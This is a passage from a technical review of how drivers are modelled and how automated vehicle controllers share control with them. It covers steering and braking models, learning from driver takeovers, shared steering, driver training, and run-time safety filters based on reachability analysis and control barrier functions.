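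These numbers are illustrative, and fitting real ones is difficult. Doubling both g and A leaves the predicted braking time unchanged, so researchers cannot tell from recorded braking times whether a driver is less sensitive or more trusting. The noise helps distinguish the two only if researchers fix its size in advance. The basic model also predicts when the driver brakes but not how hard.

### Attention as a bottleneck

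Cognitive architectures are general computer models of human thinking, with fixed rules for memory, vision and movement, in which a researcher can program a particular task. They directly represent limits such as a driver's inability to read a message and adjust the steering at the same time.

Salvucci put the two-point law inside the ACT-R architecture. Its vision, movement and thinking can run at the same time, but thinking handles one step at a time and each step takes 50 milliseconds. A steering correction needs at least three steps: one to register the near point, one to register the far point and one to issue the command. The simulated driver therefore corrects the wheel at most once every 150 milliseconds. Moving a foot between the accelerator and brake takes another 200 milliseconds to prepare and 500 to carry out. At 30 m/s, the car covers 21 metres in those 700 milliseconds.

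In Salvucci's model, the driver may do something else between corrections, but only if the car is steady and near the lane centre. On each cycle, the driver has a 20% chance of checking one of four areas, ahead or behind in the lanes to the left and right. The driver remembers what is there, but the memory fades. Before changing lanes, the driver tries to remember a nearby car in the other lane and then looks. If either step finds a car within 40 metres, the driver does not change lanes. A driver who relied on memory alone could forget a car in the blind spot and pull out, although Salvucci had not tested that prediction.

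A second task, such as dialling a phone, competes for the same thinking steps. Corrections then come later, and the car drifts further between them. The model can therefore predict the effect of an untested distraction, provided someone can write out its steps. *CogDriver*, another model built on ACT-R, adds learning and mistakes, and drives for long periods in a simulated environment.

The weakness of cognitive architectures is that the modeller has to make many choices. Salvucci chose most of the driving parameters by informal observation and used the same values for all drivers. He also wrote the rule for switching between tasks specifically for driving, because ACT-R had no general theory of how people schedule several tasks. A driver supervising automation has little steering to return to, so it is unclear what would bring their attention back to the road.

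### What the driver wants

Some researchers model the driver as pursuing a goal, which they infer from the driver's behaviour. This method is called inverse optimal control, or inverse reinforcement learning. They write down an objective function with unknown weights, then look for the weights under which the recorded driving would be the best, or nearly the best, choice.

Suppose a driver passing a lorry weighs being centred against being further away:

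J = w_c·x² + w_l·(x − 0.6)²

where x is the distance in metres from the lane centre, away from the lorry, and 0.6 metres is where the driver would go if only the lorry mattered. The cost is lowest at x = 0.6·w_l/(w_c + w_l). A driver who moves over by 0.4 metres must therefore care twice as much about the lorry as about the centre. But if the researcher had assumed 0.8 metres instead of 0.6, the same driving would imply equal weights. The inferred preference depends on the form of the cost as well as on the data.

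*Predicting Lane Keeping Behavior of Visually Distracted Drivers Using Inverse Suboptimal Control* applies the idea to attention. The driver has to stay in the lane while reading numbers from a display, so looking at the display helps with the reading but makes lane keeping harder. In the simpler comparison model, the chance of a glance depends on how uncertain the driver is about the car's state, and steering follows a version of the two-point law.

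In active inference, a related approach, the simulated driver chooses actions by how well they should lead to observations it prefers, such as a comfortable gap, and how much they should reduce its uncertainty about what is happening. A glance in the mirror can therefore be worthwhile even though it does not move the car. The researcher still has to specify which observations the driver prefers and what the driver believes about the controller.

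Game models add the controller's choices. In the steering game described earlier, the driver wants 3° left and pays a cost r for effort, while the car's steering angle is the sum of both commands. Whatever the controller does, the driver's best response is

u_d = (3° − u_c)/(1 + r)

With r = 0.1, the driver steers 2.7° left if the controller does nothing. If the controller helps by steering 2° left, the driver contributes only 0.9°. If it pulls 3° right, the driver's contribution doubles to 5.5°. Of all these families, game models give the most direct prediction of how a driver changes when assistance comes on. However, they make the strong assumption that the driver knows what the controller is doing and responds in the best way. This assumption fails for drivers who have not understood why the wheel is turning, like those in the Michigan experiment who resisted a correct swerve.

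### Networks trained on driving data

Researchers can also leave out the theory and train a neural network or another statistical model to predict the driver's next action. In *Data-driven human driver lateral control models*, Okamoto and Tsiotras (2019) compared several methods for haptic shared control. They predicted steering torque instead of steering angle because torque is the driver's own contribution in haptic control.

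One person drove a simulator round a circuit at 50 km/h in both directions, without assistance. The models used the road's curvature, the car's motion, the steering wheel angle and the driver's torque over the past second to predict the torque at the next step, 0.2 seconds later. Okamoto and Tsiotras trained each model on three quarters of the data and tested it on the remaining quarter, rotating which quarter they held out. They compared the models with a rule that repeats the last torque.

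They first ran this test on a simulated driver, and the learned methods did well. Gaussian process regression, for example, had about a third of the error of simple repetition. With the real driver, it did no better than repetition, and Gaussian mixture regression did worse. Only a tiny neural network, with two nodes in its single hidden layer, beat repetition throughout.

Okamoto and Tsiotras suspected that the other methods could not cope with a person who responds differently to the same bend on different laps. To check, they fitted a two-point model to the real driver and used it to generate data without that inconsistency. On this data, the mixture methods did much better and beat the neural network. The experiment had only one driver and no obstacles, so it is too limited to show which method is best, but it clearly shows that testing a driver model only on simulated drivers can be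 misleading.

Larger networks can handle camera images and more complicated traffic, but they need far more data. Okamoto and Tsiotras avoided deep networks for this reason, citing earlier projects that had collected 12 hours of simulated driving and 72 hours of real driving. Researchers can reduce the amount of driving data they need by adapting a foundation model, a very large network trained on broad collections of text, images or video. Such a model may also describe in words why a driver braked, but a plausible description is not a measurement of what the driver saw. General training data are also unlikely to contain many records of what people's hands and eyes do while a particular controller is steering.

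### Checking a model against people

Salvucci compared the ACT-R model with 11 people who drove the same motorway in a simulator. The people drove for 311 minutes in total and the model for 50. In the table, an R² of 1 means that the model's average follows every rise and fall in the human average. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is in the units of each measure, so an RMSE of 0.03 for gaze is three percentage points.

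| Behaviour | R² | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Steering angle through bends | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Lane position through bends | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Share of time spent looking at each area while keeping lane | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Steering angle during lane changes | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Lane position during lane changes | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Gaze during lane changes | 0.65 | 0.26 |

The difference in the last row is real. Both the people and the model shifted their gaze towards the new lane at the start of the manoeuvre, but the model's shift was much larger, with most of its attention on whichever lane it was steering by.

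The high scores are less impressive for two reasons. Salvucci adjusted the most important parameters by looking at how well the results fitted, so the comparison did not test the model on unseen drivers. He also divided each lane change into ten equal parts before averaging. Each part lasted 0.51 seconds for the people and 0.64 for the model, so the model took about 6.4 seconds to do what the people did in 5.1. The R² of 0.98 for lane position does not measure that delay, and 1.3 seconds is a large error for a controller that must predict when the car will cross the line.

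Some of the model's similarities to human drivers are better evidence for it because Salvucci did not design them in. Like the drivers, the model drifted towards the inside of bends, because it steered to hold the far point steady. Both the model and the drivers also rarely looked straight at the near point.

Another method is to ask people whether a driver seems human. Woo and Ahn (2024), in *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models*, showed 92 people simulator videos of a car cutting in. The viewers said "human" for 69% of the clips with a real driver, 74% with a cost-minimising model, 63% with a game-theory model and 35% with a rule-based one. Neither the cost-minimising nor the game-theory model differed significantly from the real driver. A higher score than real drivers get does not show that a model predicts them well. Viewers may share a mistaken idea of how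 people drive, and a manoeuvre can look natural but start two seconds too early. The study was about other cars on the road, where looking natural matters, but timing and force matter more to the person inside the car.

### Using the driver as a sensor

In the human-as-advisor design, the car uses the driver's steering to help work out where it is. *Generalized two-point visual control model of human steering for accurate state estimation* (Mai, Sears and colleagues, 2024) tested this design on a road with both old and new lane markings, a combination that confuses lane-centring cameras but rarely people.

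In the simulation, the camera detects two possible lane centres, 1.8 metres apart. It measures y + b, where y is the car's true distance from the lane centre and b is the error from following the wrong markings. Camera data alone cannot separate y from b, but the driver can tell which markings are real and steers according to y only.

The estimator therefore keeps both possibilities open, each with a probability of one half to begin with. For each, a steering model predicts what the driver should do. The estimator compares the predictions with the driver's actual steering and shifts probability towards the better match. Suppose the car is left of one lane centre and right of the other, so that the model predicts 1° right in the first case and 2.6° left in the second. The driver steers 1.5° right. If the model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2°, the first possibility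 is favoured by

exp[(4.1² − 0.5²)/(2 × 2²)] ≈ 7.9 to 1

which raises its probability from 50% to 89%. A second observation like it would bring that to 98%, but only if the two errors are independent. If the model is wrong in the same way every time, the estimator becomes confident without good reason.

Mai and colleagues extended the two-point law for this purpose. Their version uses the last two steering angles, four successive values of the near angle, the current far angle and the car's sideways speed. They fitted it to a single 30-second drive by one person, then applied it to nine people on a straight simulated road. With this model, the average error in the estimated sideways position was between 0.17 and 0.25 metres, depending on the driver. Without any human input, the error was 0.9 metres, half the distance between the two lane centres, as expected of an estimator that cannot distinguish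 between them.

Mai and colleagues also report that their model cut the error in predicted steering by 85% on average compared with the two-point model. The improvement over a correctly written two-point law could be much smaller. Salvucci's law uses the change in each angle, but the equation they print for their baseline adds the current and previous angles. The baseline's R² was close to zero for every driver, so it predicted no better than each driver's average steering angle would have. Their own model was less accurate on bends, with its R² falling from 0.97 to 0.67 for the one person who drove a curved track.

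The result for the car's position does not depend on the baseline, and the design makes good use of the driver's eyesight. But everyone in this experiment drove the car themselves, whereas the design is intended for a car that the controller drives, treating the person's steering as advice.

### The driver changes when the controller is on

A model fitted to manual driving describes a driver whose steering moves the car and who gets no help. These conditions may no longer hold once a controller is active.

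A driver can steer less when lane centring is on without changing the car's path. Suppose a driver steering alone corrects sideways errors with a gain of 4, in arbitrary units. Lane centring comes on with a gain of 3, and the driver relaxes to a gain of 1. The total is still 4, so on a straight road the car returns to the centre as before. A researcher who recorded only the car's position and the angle of its tyres would conclude that the driver had not changed. If lane centring then dropped out, the correction towards the centre would be a quarter as strong until the driver noticed and made up the difference.

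In *Analysis of human steering behavior differences in human-in-control and autonomy-in-control driving*, Mai, Julius and Mishra (2024) tested whether the extended steering model still describes a person's steering when an automated controller drives the car. One person completed 20 simulated drives of 30 seconds each on a straight road with confusing lane markings. The person controlled the car in ten of the drives. In the other ten, the controller drove and used the person's steering only to help estimate the car's position.

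They looked first for patterns in the prediction errors, because a pattern means that the model has missed something predictable in the driver's steering. The errors looked like random noise in all ten manual drives and in none of the ten automated ones. The average error under automation was more than three standard deviations from the average in manual driving. In statistical comparisons between the two sets, every pair of drives differed.

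This is direct evidence that a steering model can fail when control passes between driver and automation, but it comes from one person and an unusual setup in which the steering wheel had no direct effect on the car. Someone who turns the wheel and sees the car stay on its course may turn it further or give up. A driver whose torque still affects the car might behave differently, so this evidence doesn't show how people steer under haptic shared control or ordinary lane centring.

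The errors under automation were similar from drive to drive. Mai, Julius and Mishra took this as a sign that a different model could predict the person's steering when the controller is in charge. They did not fit such a model, and they left for later work whether changing the controller's settings would change the person's steering again. If it does, a software update that changes those settings could make a driver model out of date.

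Braking presents a similar problem because two models could explain the same behavior. In Zhou and colleagues' simulator, drivers generally braked later when the automation kept half the control. An accumulation model could reproduce this delay with a higher threshold, and a game model could reproduce it by assuming that the driver leaves some of the work to the controller. An experiment could distinguish the models by switching off the assistance without warning in some trials. The driver in the accumulation model would still wait for more evidence before braking, while the driver in the game model, who is assumed to know what the controller is doing, would make up for the lost assistance at once.

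Fitting driver models with assistance on also requires separate records of the driver's and the controller's commands. Many cars already have the equipment to do this for steering, since they measure the torque on the steering wheel to run the power steering, as Okamoto and Tsiotras point out. Their own simulator did not measure it, so they had to estimate it from the wheel's movement. A model fitted to such records would still describe drivers at only one stage of getting used to the system. A driver may hold the wheel tightly in the first hour with lane centring and barely touch it after three months of uneventful commuting.

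## Controllers that learn from and with the driver

Drivers adapt to a controller as they use it, and some controllers also adapt to the driver. A controller can learn while the car is moving, but more often the manufacturer trains a new version of the software on recordings from many cars and sends it out as an update.

### From demonstrations to takeovers

In imitation learning, a person demonstrates how to drive and the controller copies them. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, records the sensor measurements and the person's commands, then trains a network to give the same commands for the same measurements.

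Small errors tend to carry such a controller into unfamiliar positions. An algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", addresses this by letting the half-trained controller drive some of the time, so that the car reaches those positions while the person continues to supply the right command. At every moment, a weighted coin toss decides whose command the car follows. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that this random switching suits people badly. If the steering wheel works only some of the time, it seems to lag, and the driver may make overcorrections that then become training data.

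In the "human-gated" version, the controller drives until the person judges the situation unsafe and takes over. The person then has sole control until they hand it back, and the algorithm learns only from their commands during that time.

### One intervention, step by step

Suppose the controller is steering too close to a parked van. The driver turns the wheel at 12.0 seconds, steers round the van and hands back control at 15.0 seconds. The system records ten times a second.

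When the driver takes over from the controller at 12.0 seconds, HG-DAgger adds 30 pairs to its training data. Each pair contains an observation, such as the car's position, speed and distance from the nearest obstacle, and the steering and speed the driver chose. HG-DAgger also records the controller's "doubt" at the moment of takeover. The controller consists of several networks trained for the same job, and doubt measures how much their commands disagree. The 12 seconds before the takeover add nothing to the training data, even though they include the controller's mistake.

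At the end of the round, the algorithm retrains the networks on all the old and new pairs together. Suppose the old data contain 100 moments with nearly identical measurements in which the driver steered 1°, while in the 30 new ones the driver steered 4°. If the measurements do not distinguish the two situations, the command with the smallest average squared error is

(100 × 1° + 30 × 4°) / 130 = 1.7°

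and the car may still hit the van. It would take many more corrections, or a measurement that separates the two situations, to bring the command close to 4°.

The algorithm also sets a doubt threshold by averaging the most recent quarter of the recorded doubts. In simulation, the trained controller had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when its starting doubt was above this threshold as when it was below.

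Kelly and colleagues also tried the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The HG-DAgger controller had no collisions and never left the road. Ordinary DAgger had one collision and left the road once, while behavioural cloning had one collision and left the road six times. Judging by the reported rates, those two controllers each drove only about a kilometre. Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for more tests, and warn that the method does not suit tasks in which a person cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it.

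### Takeovers as a cost

In reinforcement learning, the controller tries different actions and learns which ones earn the highest total reward. A person can act as its guardian, with each takeover counting as a cost:

reward = progress − c × (number of takeovers)

The controller learns to avoid whatever tends to lead to a takeover, including decisions made several seconds earlier, rather than to copy the driver's correction.

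However, the average penalty depends on the driver as well as the driving. Suppose the controller gains 5 points for overtaking a lorry and loses 100 if the driver takes over. If an attentive driver takes over in 10% of these manoeuvres, overtaking is worth 5 − 10 = −5 points on average, and the controller learns to stay behind the lorry. If an inattentive driver takes over in only 2% of equally dangerous manoeuvres, overtaking is worth 5 − 2 = 3 points, and the controller learns to overtake.

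A person can also guide the learning by showing the controller what to do. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI*, found that live guidance improved training even when it came from non-experts. The method in *Q-Advantage Integrated Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses sparse and imperfect demonstrations early in training and explores more later. Across three safety-critical tasks, it improved sample efficiency by 167% over standard reinforcement learning and performance by 14% over an earlier human-guided method. If sample efficiency means learning per unit of experience, the controller needed about 37% as much experience as the standard method. The controller also ran on a real car.

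### What a takeover means

A recording shows that the driver took over, but not why. The reason matters because different reasons can cause different errors in what the controller learns.

| What happened | What the recording shows | What the controller may wrongly learn |
|---|---|---|
| The driver reacted late to a danger | Bad driving, then a hard correction | To wait and then swerve |
| The driver felt uncomfortable | A correction to safe driving | That the manoeuvre was dangerous |
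| The driver preferred another route or lane | A correction to safe driving | That every driver would want the change |
| The cameras missed some debris | A correction | To be more cautious when the road is clear |
| The driver missed a danger | No takeover | That the driving was good |

Suppose a car passes 1,000 parked vehicles and comes dangerously close to 20 of them. The driver takes over in 15 of the dangerous passes and in 60 of the safe ones, so only a fifth of the takeovers occur in dangerous passes. The other five dangerous passes are among the 925 in which the driver does not take over. A controller that treats all 925 as good examples will copy the five dangerous ones too.

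Drivers are also inconsistent. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that people act partly on what they remember, so they may respond differently to the same situation. This inconsistency seemed to cause trouble for most of Okamoto and Tsiotras's driver models.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, tried to sort takeovers automatically. They trained a model on the controller's past experience to predict how other road users would move. If someone near the car did something to which the model assigned almost no probability, such as a cyclist suddenly speeding up, the algorithm treated that as the cause of the takeover. If it found no such behaviour, it classified the takeover as casual and discarded it.

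The algorithm correctly found no cause in 92.5% of 2,400 moments of normal driving, which stood in for casual takeovers. However, if the controller drives too close to a lorry that is behaving normally, the algorithm finds no unusual behaviour and discards the driver's correction, even though the controller was at fault.

The team also showed that the controller's improvement depends on where each training example starts. They reconstructed real takeovers in a simulator and used fewer than 5% of them for reinforcement learning. When training started from the moment of takeover, the controller hardly improved, because the mistake had usually come earlier. When training started from the first unusual behaviour, the controller passed 82% of the tests with a rushing cyclist or pedestrian and 81% of those with a car cutting in. After training on plain replays of the recordings, it passed 55% and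 58%, respectively.

### Training on takeovers from real cars

Several recent projects used substitutes for real takeovers. In *TakeAD*, by Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), the "expert" is a program with perfect knowledge of the simulated traffic. It takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs too much from the controller's. The controller first imitates these corrections and then learns to prefer them to its own commands. Liu and colleagues report a driving score 12.5% higher than the previous best method's. Unlike a human driver, the program is never distracted and never takes over just to use a different exit, so the result does not show how well the method copes with human takeovers. *CoReVLA* (2025) had people take over in an immersive simulator. For automated buses, *DTCCL* (2025) generates safe and unsafe variations of each takeover scene by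 changing the surrounding traffic, and reports planning performance 48.6% better than with direct retraining.

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used 11,162 takeovers by drivers or safety testers in supervised cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. About 36% of the raw takeovers involved navigation, 34% lane changes and 22% obstacle avoidance.

Copying these recordings can teach a controller to react late, as the parked van example shows. The controller plans six seconds ahead. At 10.0 seconds, the next six seconds of the recording contain two seconds of driving towards the van, then four seconds with the driver in control. A controller that copies this path learns to keep driving towards the van for two seconds before responding.

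Ren and colleagues therefore made extra versions of the recorded path in which the driver's correction starts between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier. Because the driver may have had no good reason to take over, they also included the controller's own 32 planned paths and random variations on them. A second network scored all the candidates. In the six seconds before a takeover, the best candidate replaced the recorded path if it scored clearly higher, which happened about a third of the time. The controller then trained on the revised paths.

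The table shows how often each version completed a test scene without a collision or other failure.

| Scene | Before training on takeovers | Copying the recordings | Using revised paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.4% | 78.9% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Junction | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
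| Left turn across traffic | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All 587 scenes | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

Real takeovers therefore contain useful information, and correcting their timing makes them more useful. But the tests used computer reconstructions of recorded scenes, in which the other vehicles repeated their original movements whatever the car did. The tests also did not measure comfort, so they cannot show whether the new controller would have satisfied drivers who took over because they were uncomfortable. The best version still failed in nearly one scene in five, though the scenes were difficult ones from other takeover recordings, so the percentages do not describe ordinary driving.

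The scoring network also learned to give the recorded path a lower score whenever a takeover followed, whatever the reason for the takeover. Including the controller's own plans among the candidates reduces this problem, because the original plan can still get the best score if the driver took over unnecessarily.

### Learning one driver's preferences

If a driver takes over because of personal taste, it makes more sense to change that driver's car than the whole fleet. The Georgia Tech project on CPS-VO planned to use federated learning to find out how preferences differ between drivers. In this method, each car trains on its own data and shares what it has learned instead of the recordings. The researchers planned to test the system in simulation and then with people in a driving simulator, but the abstract gives no results.

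Controllers can also learn from explicit feedback. In *PORF-DDPG*, people roughly rate how accurately a reward model scores driving, and their ratings are used to improve the model. Ratings avoid some of the guesswork in interpreting steering, although people can rate only what they notice. *LLMs in the Loop*, a survey of language-model assistants, describes systems that keep a profile of each driver and use it to choose warnings. If several people drive the car, such a system also has to identify who is driving.

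### Learning from steering torque

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Driven Shared Steering Control of Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, designed a controller that learns to share the steering wheel without a ready-made model of the driver or exact data about the car. It measures the driver's torque and the car's movement, and adds its own command

u = −K·x + f·ρ

where x describes the car's motion and position in the lane, ρ is the curvature of the road, and K and f are what the controller learns.

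It learns K by adaptive dynamic programming, a way of improving a control law from measurements. The goal is to minimise

J = ∫ (q·|e|² + ū²) dt

where e is the car's deviation from steady driving in the lane centre, ū is the controller's effort beyond what the bend requires, and q sets the importance of accuracy. The controller starts with a K that already keeps the car stable. For two seconds it adds small, varying commands to the steering and records what happens. From these data it calculates how well the current K performs, finds a better one and repeats the calculation until K stops changing.

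It then adjusts f from bend to bend, using the driver's torque on the previous one. As it does so, the driver's torque settles too. From each bend to the next, the distance from its final value shrinks by the factor

K_c / (K_c + k·l)

where K_c is how strongly the driver reacts to the near point on the road, k is the controller's gain on the sideways error, and l is how far ahead it measures that error. With K_c = 35, k = 10 and l = 5 metres, one of the simulated settings, the factor is 0.41. After three bends, only 7% of the original difference remains.

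The stability proof treats the driver and the car as a feedback loop. A disturbance dies out if it shrinks on every trip round this loop. The proof guarantees this when q is larger than c₂, an upper bound on how strongly the driver responds to the car's errors. Huang and colleagues suggest estimating c₂ from past data on many drivers.

By the paper's formula, c₂ is about 77,000 for the simulated driver, but the simulations used q values of 100, 500 and 10,000. The controller still kept the car closer to the lane centre than the driver did alone. The condition on q is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller q can work, but the proof does not cover those runs.

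The proof also assumes constant speed, small angles, bends of constant curvature and a driver who follows a fixed linear version of the two-point law. A tired driver, or one who deliberately leaves the lane centre, would break these assumptions. If the driver's habits change, the algorithm has to start again. The tests used only a simulated driver, whose torque swung more when q was higher.

### When the car teaches the driver

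Drivers can also learn from the controller. In *Cyber Racing Coach*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025) used haptic shared control to teach 48 people to steer a simulated race car. The automation controlled the speed throughout. Each person drove eight test runs without steering help, then 25 training runs and, after a ten-minute break, eight more test runs without steering help.

One group trained without assistance. A second had full assistance, in which a motor cancelled the driver's torque and the automation steered. For the third, assistance faded from full to none, more quickly for drivers who scored well. The score, out of 100, combined lap time with how far the car strayed off the track. Drivers who didn't complete a lap scored lower.

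| | No assistance | Full assistance | Fading assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score before training | 43.5 | 39.2 | 49.6 |
| Average score after training | 68.0 | 63.4 | 86.8 |
| Improvement, in points | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Lap time after training | 112.2 s | 111.9 s | 108.8 s |
| Area outside the track after training | 64 m² | 111 m² | 19 m² |

The full-assistance group scored about 95 by the end of training, then fell to 63 when the assistance stopped. Shen and colleagues think the sudden change confused these drivers and made them turn late. The drivers whose assistance faded gradually completed every test lap.

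The fading group started with a higher average score, although the difference was not statistically significant. It still improved by about 12 points more than the others, a smaller advantage than in the final scores. The full-assistance drivers had almost no influence on the steering during training, so their result is weak evidence about gentler, constant help. The test came after only a ten-minute break, so the experiment could show only short-term learning. The method remains untested as a way to help ordinary drivers keep their skills over months of assisted driving.

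### When both adapt

If the driver and the controller learn at the same time, each is learning from behaviour that is changing. Suppose a driver likes to leave an extra 60 cm when passing lorries. At first the controller leaves no extra room, so the driver adds all 60 cm. After each pass, the controller adds half of the driver's latest correction to its own position, while the driver changes their habit by half of the latest error. Over the first seven passes, the extra room is

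60, 90, 105, 105, 94, 77 and 60 cm

On the eighth pass the distance drops to 47 cm. It eventually settles at 60 cm, but for several passes the car moves much further over than the driver wants. This would not happen if only the driver or only the controller adapted. The driver could keep adding 60 cm, or the controller could gradually take over while the driver made up the exact difference each time.

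Suppose the distance has settled and the driver no longer corrects it. A software update then resets the controller's learned position to zero. At the next lorry, the car passes 60 cm closer than the driver expects, and the driver has lost the habit of moving over.

An update can cause the same problem without erasing any personal settings. For comparison, Ren and colleagues tested a method that adjusts the recorded paths with fixed rules before training. With this method, success rose from 61.4% to 84.2% when meeting oncoming traffic but fell from 86.9% to 81.6% when another car cut in. A driver who had learned when to step in with the old version would now be too cautious with oncoming traffic and not cautious enough when another car cut in. Almost none of this would be visible in the overall success rate, which rose only from 70.9% to 71.9%.

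*Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* addresses part of the problem. More training does not always improve a controller, so the paper proposes a method meant to ensure that further training never makes performance worse. But even an improvement can surprise the driver. In one of Ren and colleagues' test scenes, the old controller braked at about 2.5 m/s² and hit a pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder, at about 3.8 m/s². A driver used to the old version might press the brake when the new one was already stopping the car.

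Drivers may adjust more easily if the car shows how it makes decisions. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2026), published in *Nature*, reports that explanations based on recognisable concepts helped drivers understand and predict the behaviour of a real automated car. After an update, the most useful explanations would cover situations where the car now behaves differently, so that drivers don't have to discover each change on the road.

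## Safety rules enforced while the car is moving

Road tests alone take too long to show that a controller is safe. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that any change to the controller's planning software would mean starting the tests again. Engineers can instead use run-time assurance, in which a simpler program checks every command from a learned controller or the driver while the car is moving.

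Run-time assurance needs a monitor and a backup manoeuvre, such as braking in lane. Before passing on a command, the monitor predicts where the car would be a moment later and checks that the backup would still work from there. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 50 metres from a stationary lorry, and the backup is to brake at 5 m/s², which takes 40 metres. If the driver accelerates at 1 m/s² for a tenth of a second, the car will be 48 metres from the lorry and need 40.4 metres to stop, so the monitor lets the command through. Only the monitor and the backup have to be correct, and both can be much simpler than a network that drives from camera images.

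### Safe sets

A car's state is the list of numbers that matter for its safety, such as its speed and its distance from an obstacle. The failure set contains the states that count as accidents. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), a paper on computer-assisted racing, defines these as the states in which the car is off the track or touching another car.

Being outside the failure set at this moment is not enough. A car doing 20 m/s, 30 metres from the lorry, has not hit anything yet, but if it can't steer round the lorry or brake harder than 5 m/s², it will. The safe set leaves out such states. It contains only those from which some sequence of commands keeps the car out of the failure set for good. With d as the distance to the lorry and v as the speed, the safe set in this example is

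d ≥ v²/(2 × 5)

Mathematicians call a set "forward invariant" if a car that starts in it stays in it. The same car may stay in the set under one control rule and leave it under another. A safe set can also be needlessly small. For example, a set that includes only being parked with the engine off is safe but not useful. Designers look for the largest safe set they can find because it leaves the driver the most freedom.

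### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis finds the safe set by working backwards from failure. Oh and colleagues write the central equation as

V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u V(f(x, u)) }

Here x is the state, g(x) is the current safety margin (such as the distance to the lorry), u is a command, and f(x, u) is the next state. V(x) is the smallest margin the car will have from now on if it gets the best possible commands. At 20 m/s and 50 metres from the lorry, V is 10 metres, because the car can stop with 10 metres to spare. The largest safe set consists of all states in which V is zero or more.

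To allow for gusts of wind or errors in the vehicle model, engineers add an imaginary opponent who always chooses the worst disturbance d:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d)) }

The main difficulty is computation. If a computer stores 100 values for each variable in the state, six variables give a trillion combinations and eight give ten thousand trillion. According to Oh and colleagues, standard methods can typically handle no more than six variables. They instead trained a neural network to estimate the margin, which took more than three weeks. Because the estimate can be wrong, the mathematical guarantee no longer applies automatically.

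Whether a car can stop in time also depends on the road's friction. Stopping from a speed of v m/s takes v²/(2μ × 9.81) metres, where μ is the friction coefficient. At 30 m/s, that is 51 metres when μ = 0.9 but 115 metres when μ = 0.4. A safe set calculated for μ = 0.9 would therefore include a car travelling at 30 m/s, 60 metres from an obstacle, even though the car couldn't stop in time if μ were 0.4.

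Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, trained one network for many conditions. Its inputs include the track boundaries ahead and the assumed friction and size of disturbances. In simulation, the network kept the car within the boundaries on 11 unfamiliar tracks, at friction coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0. Its intervention rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the rates for networks trained on each particular track.

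They then tested it on a full-size car near the limit of its grip, driven either by a racing controller or by a professional driver they had told to approach the boundary. The car stayed within the boundaries in every session. However, they measured its position at its centre of gravity, so a wheel could have crossed a boundary without counting as a failure. They call the network "an uncertified certificate" because they tested its safety but did not prove it.

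### Control barrier functions

A monitor that waits until the edge of the safe set has to intervene with full force. Control barrier functions make the intervention gradual. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, then requires

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge, h may not fall any further. Well inside the set it may fall, but more slowly as the edge gets closer. If α(h) = kh, for example, h can never drop below h(0)·e^(−kt), which gets closer to zero without reaching it. This is the proof that the car stays in the safe set.

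For the lorry, h = d − v²/10. Since d shrinks at the rate v, and v changes at the rate a (the car's acceleration), the condition becomes

a ≤ 5·(kh/v − 1)

The table gives the highest acceleration it permits at 20 m/s, compared with a "last-resort" filter that intervenes only at the edge.

| Distance to lorry | h | Limit with k = 1 | Limit with k = 2 | Last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 m/s² | 5 m/s² | No limit |
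| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² | 0 m/s² | No limit |
| 45 m | 5 m | −3.75 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² | No limit |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

The safety filter then finds the permitted command nearest to the driver's:

minimise |u − u_driver|² subject to ḣ ≥ −α(h)

With k = 1 and 50 metres to go, the filter replaces a driver's request to accelerate at 1 m/s² with braking at 2.5 m/s², but it does not intervene if the driver is already braking at 3 m/s². When the command includes steering as well as braking, the filter selects the safe combination closest to the one the driver requested.

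Oh and colleagues compared the two kinds of filter with 83 people in a racing simulator. Each person drove alone for five minutes, then for ten minutes with a gradual filter, a last-resort filter or no filter, then alone for five more. Both filters used the same trained network, so they differed only in how they intervened.

The gradual filter was active for 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter. But it changed the driver's input less, by an average of 0.184 compared with 0.305, on a scale where going from full left lock to full right lock counts as 2. Drivers felt significantly more in control with the gradual filter than with the last-resort one, and left the track significantly less often with it than with no filter.

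The experiment does not show that gradual filtering is safer than last-resort filtering, because the difference in accidents between them was not significant. Neither filter significantly reduced collisions with the other car. Oh and colleagues warn that long-term users of the gradual filter may come to rely on it and fail to develop their own skill.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The lorry in these examples stands still, but other drivers move, and no rule can protect a car from all of them. A car boxed in on a motorway can't stop the cars around it from swerving into it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) therefore aims only to ensure that a car following it never causes an accident, provided that others stay within stated limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed RSS at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems.

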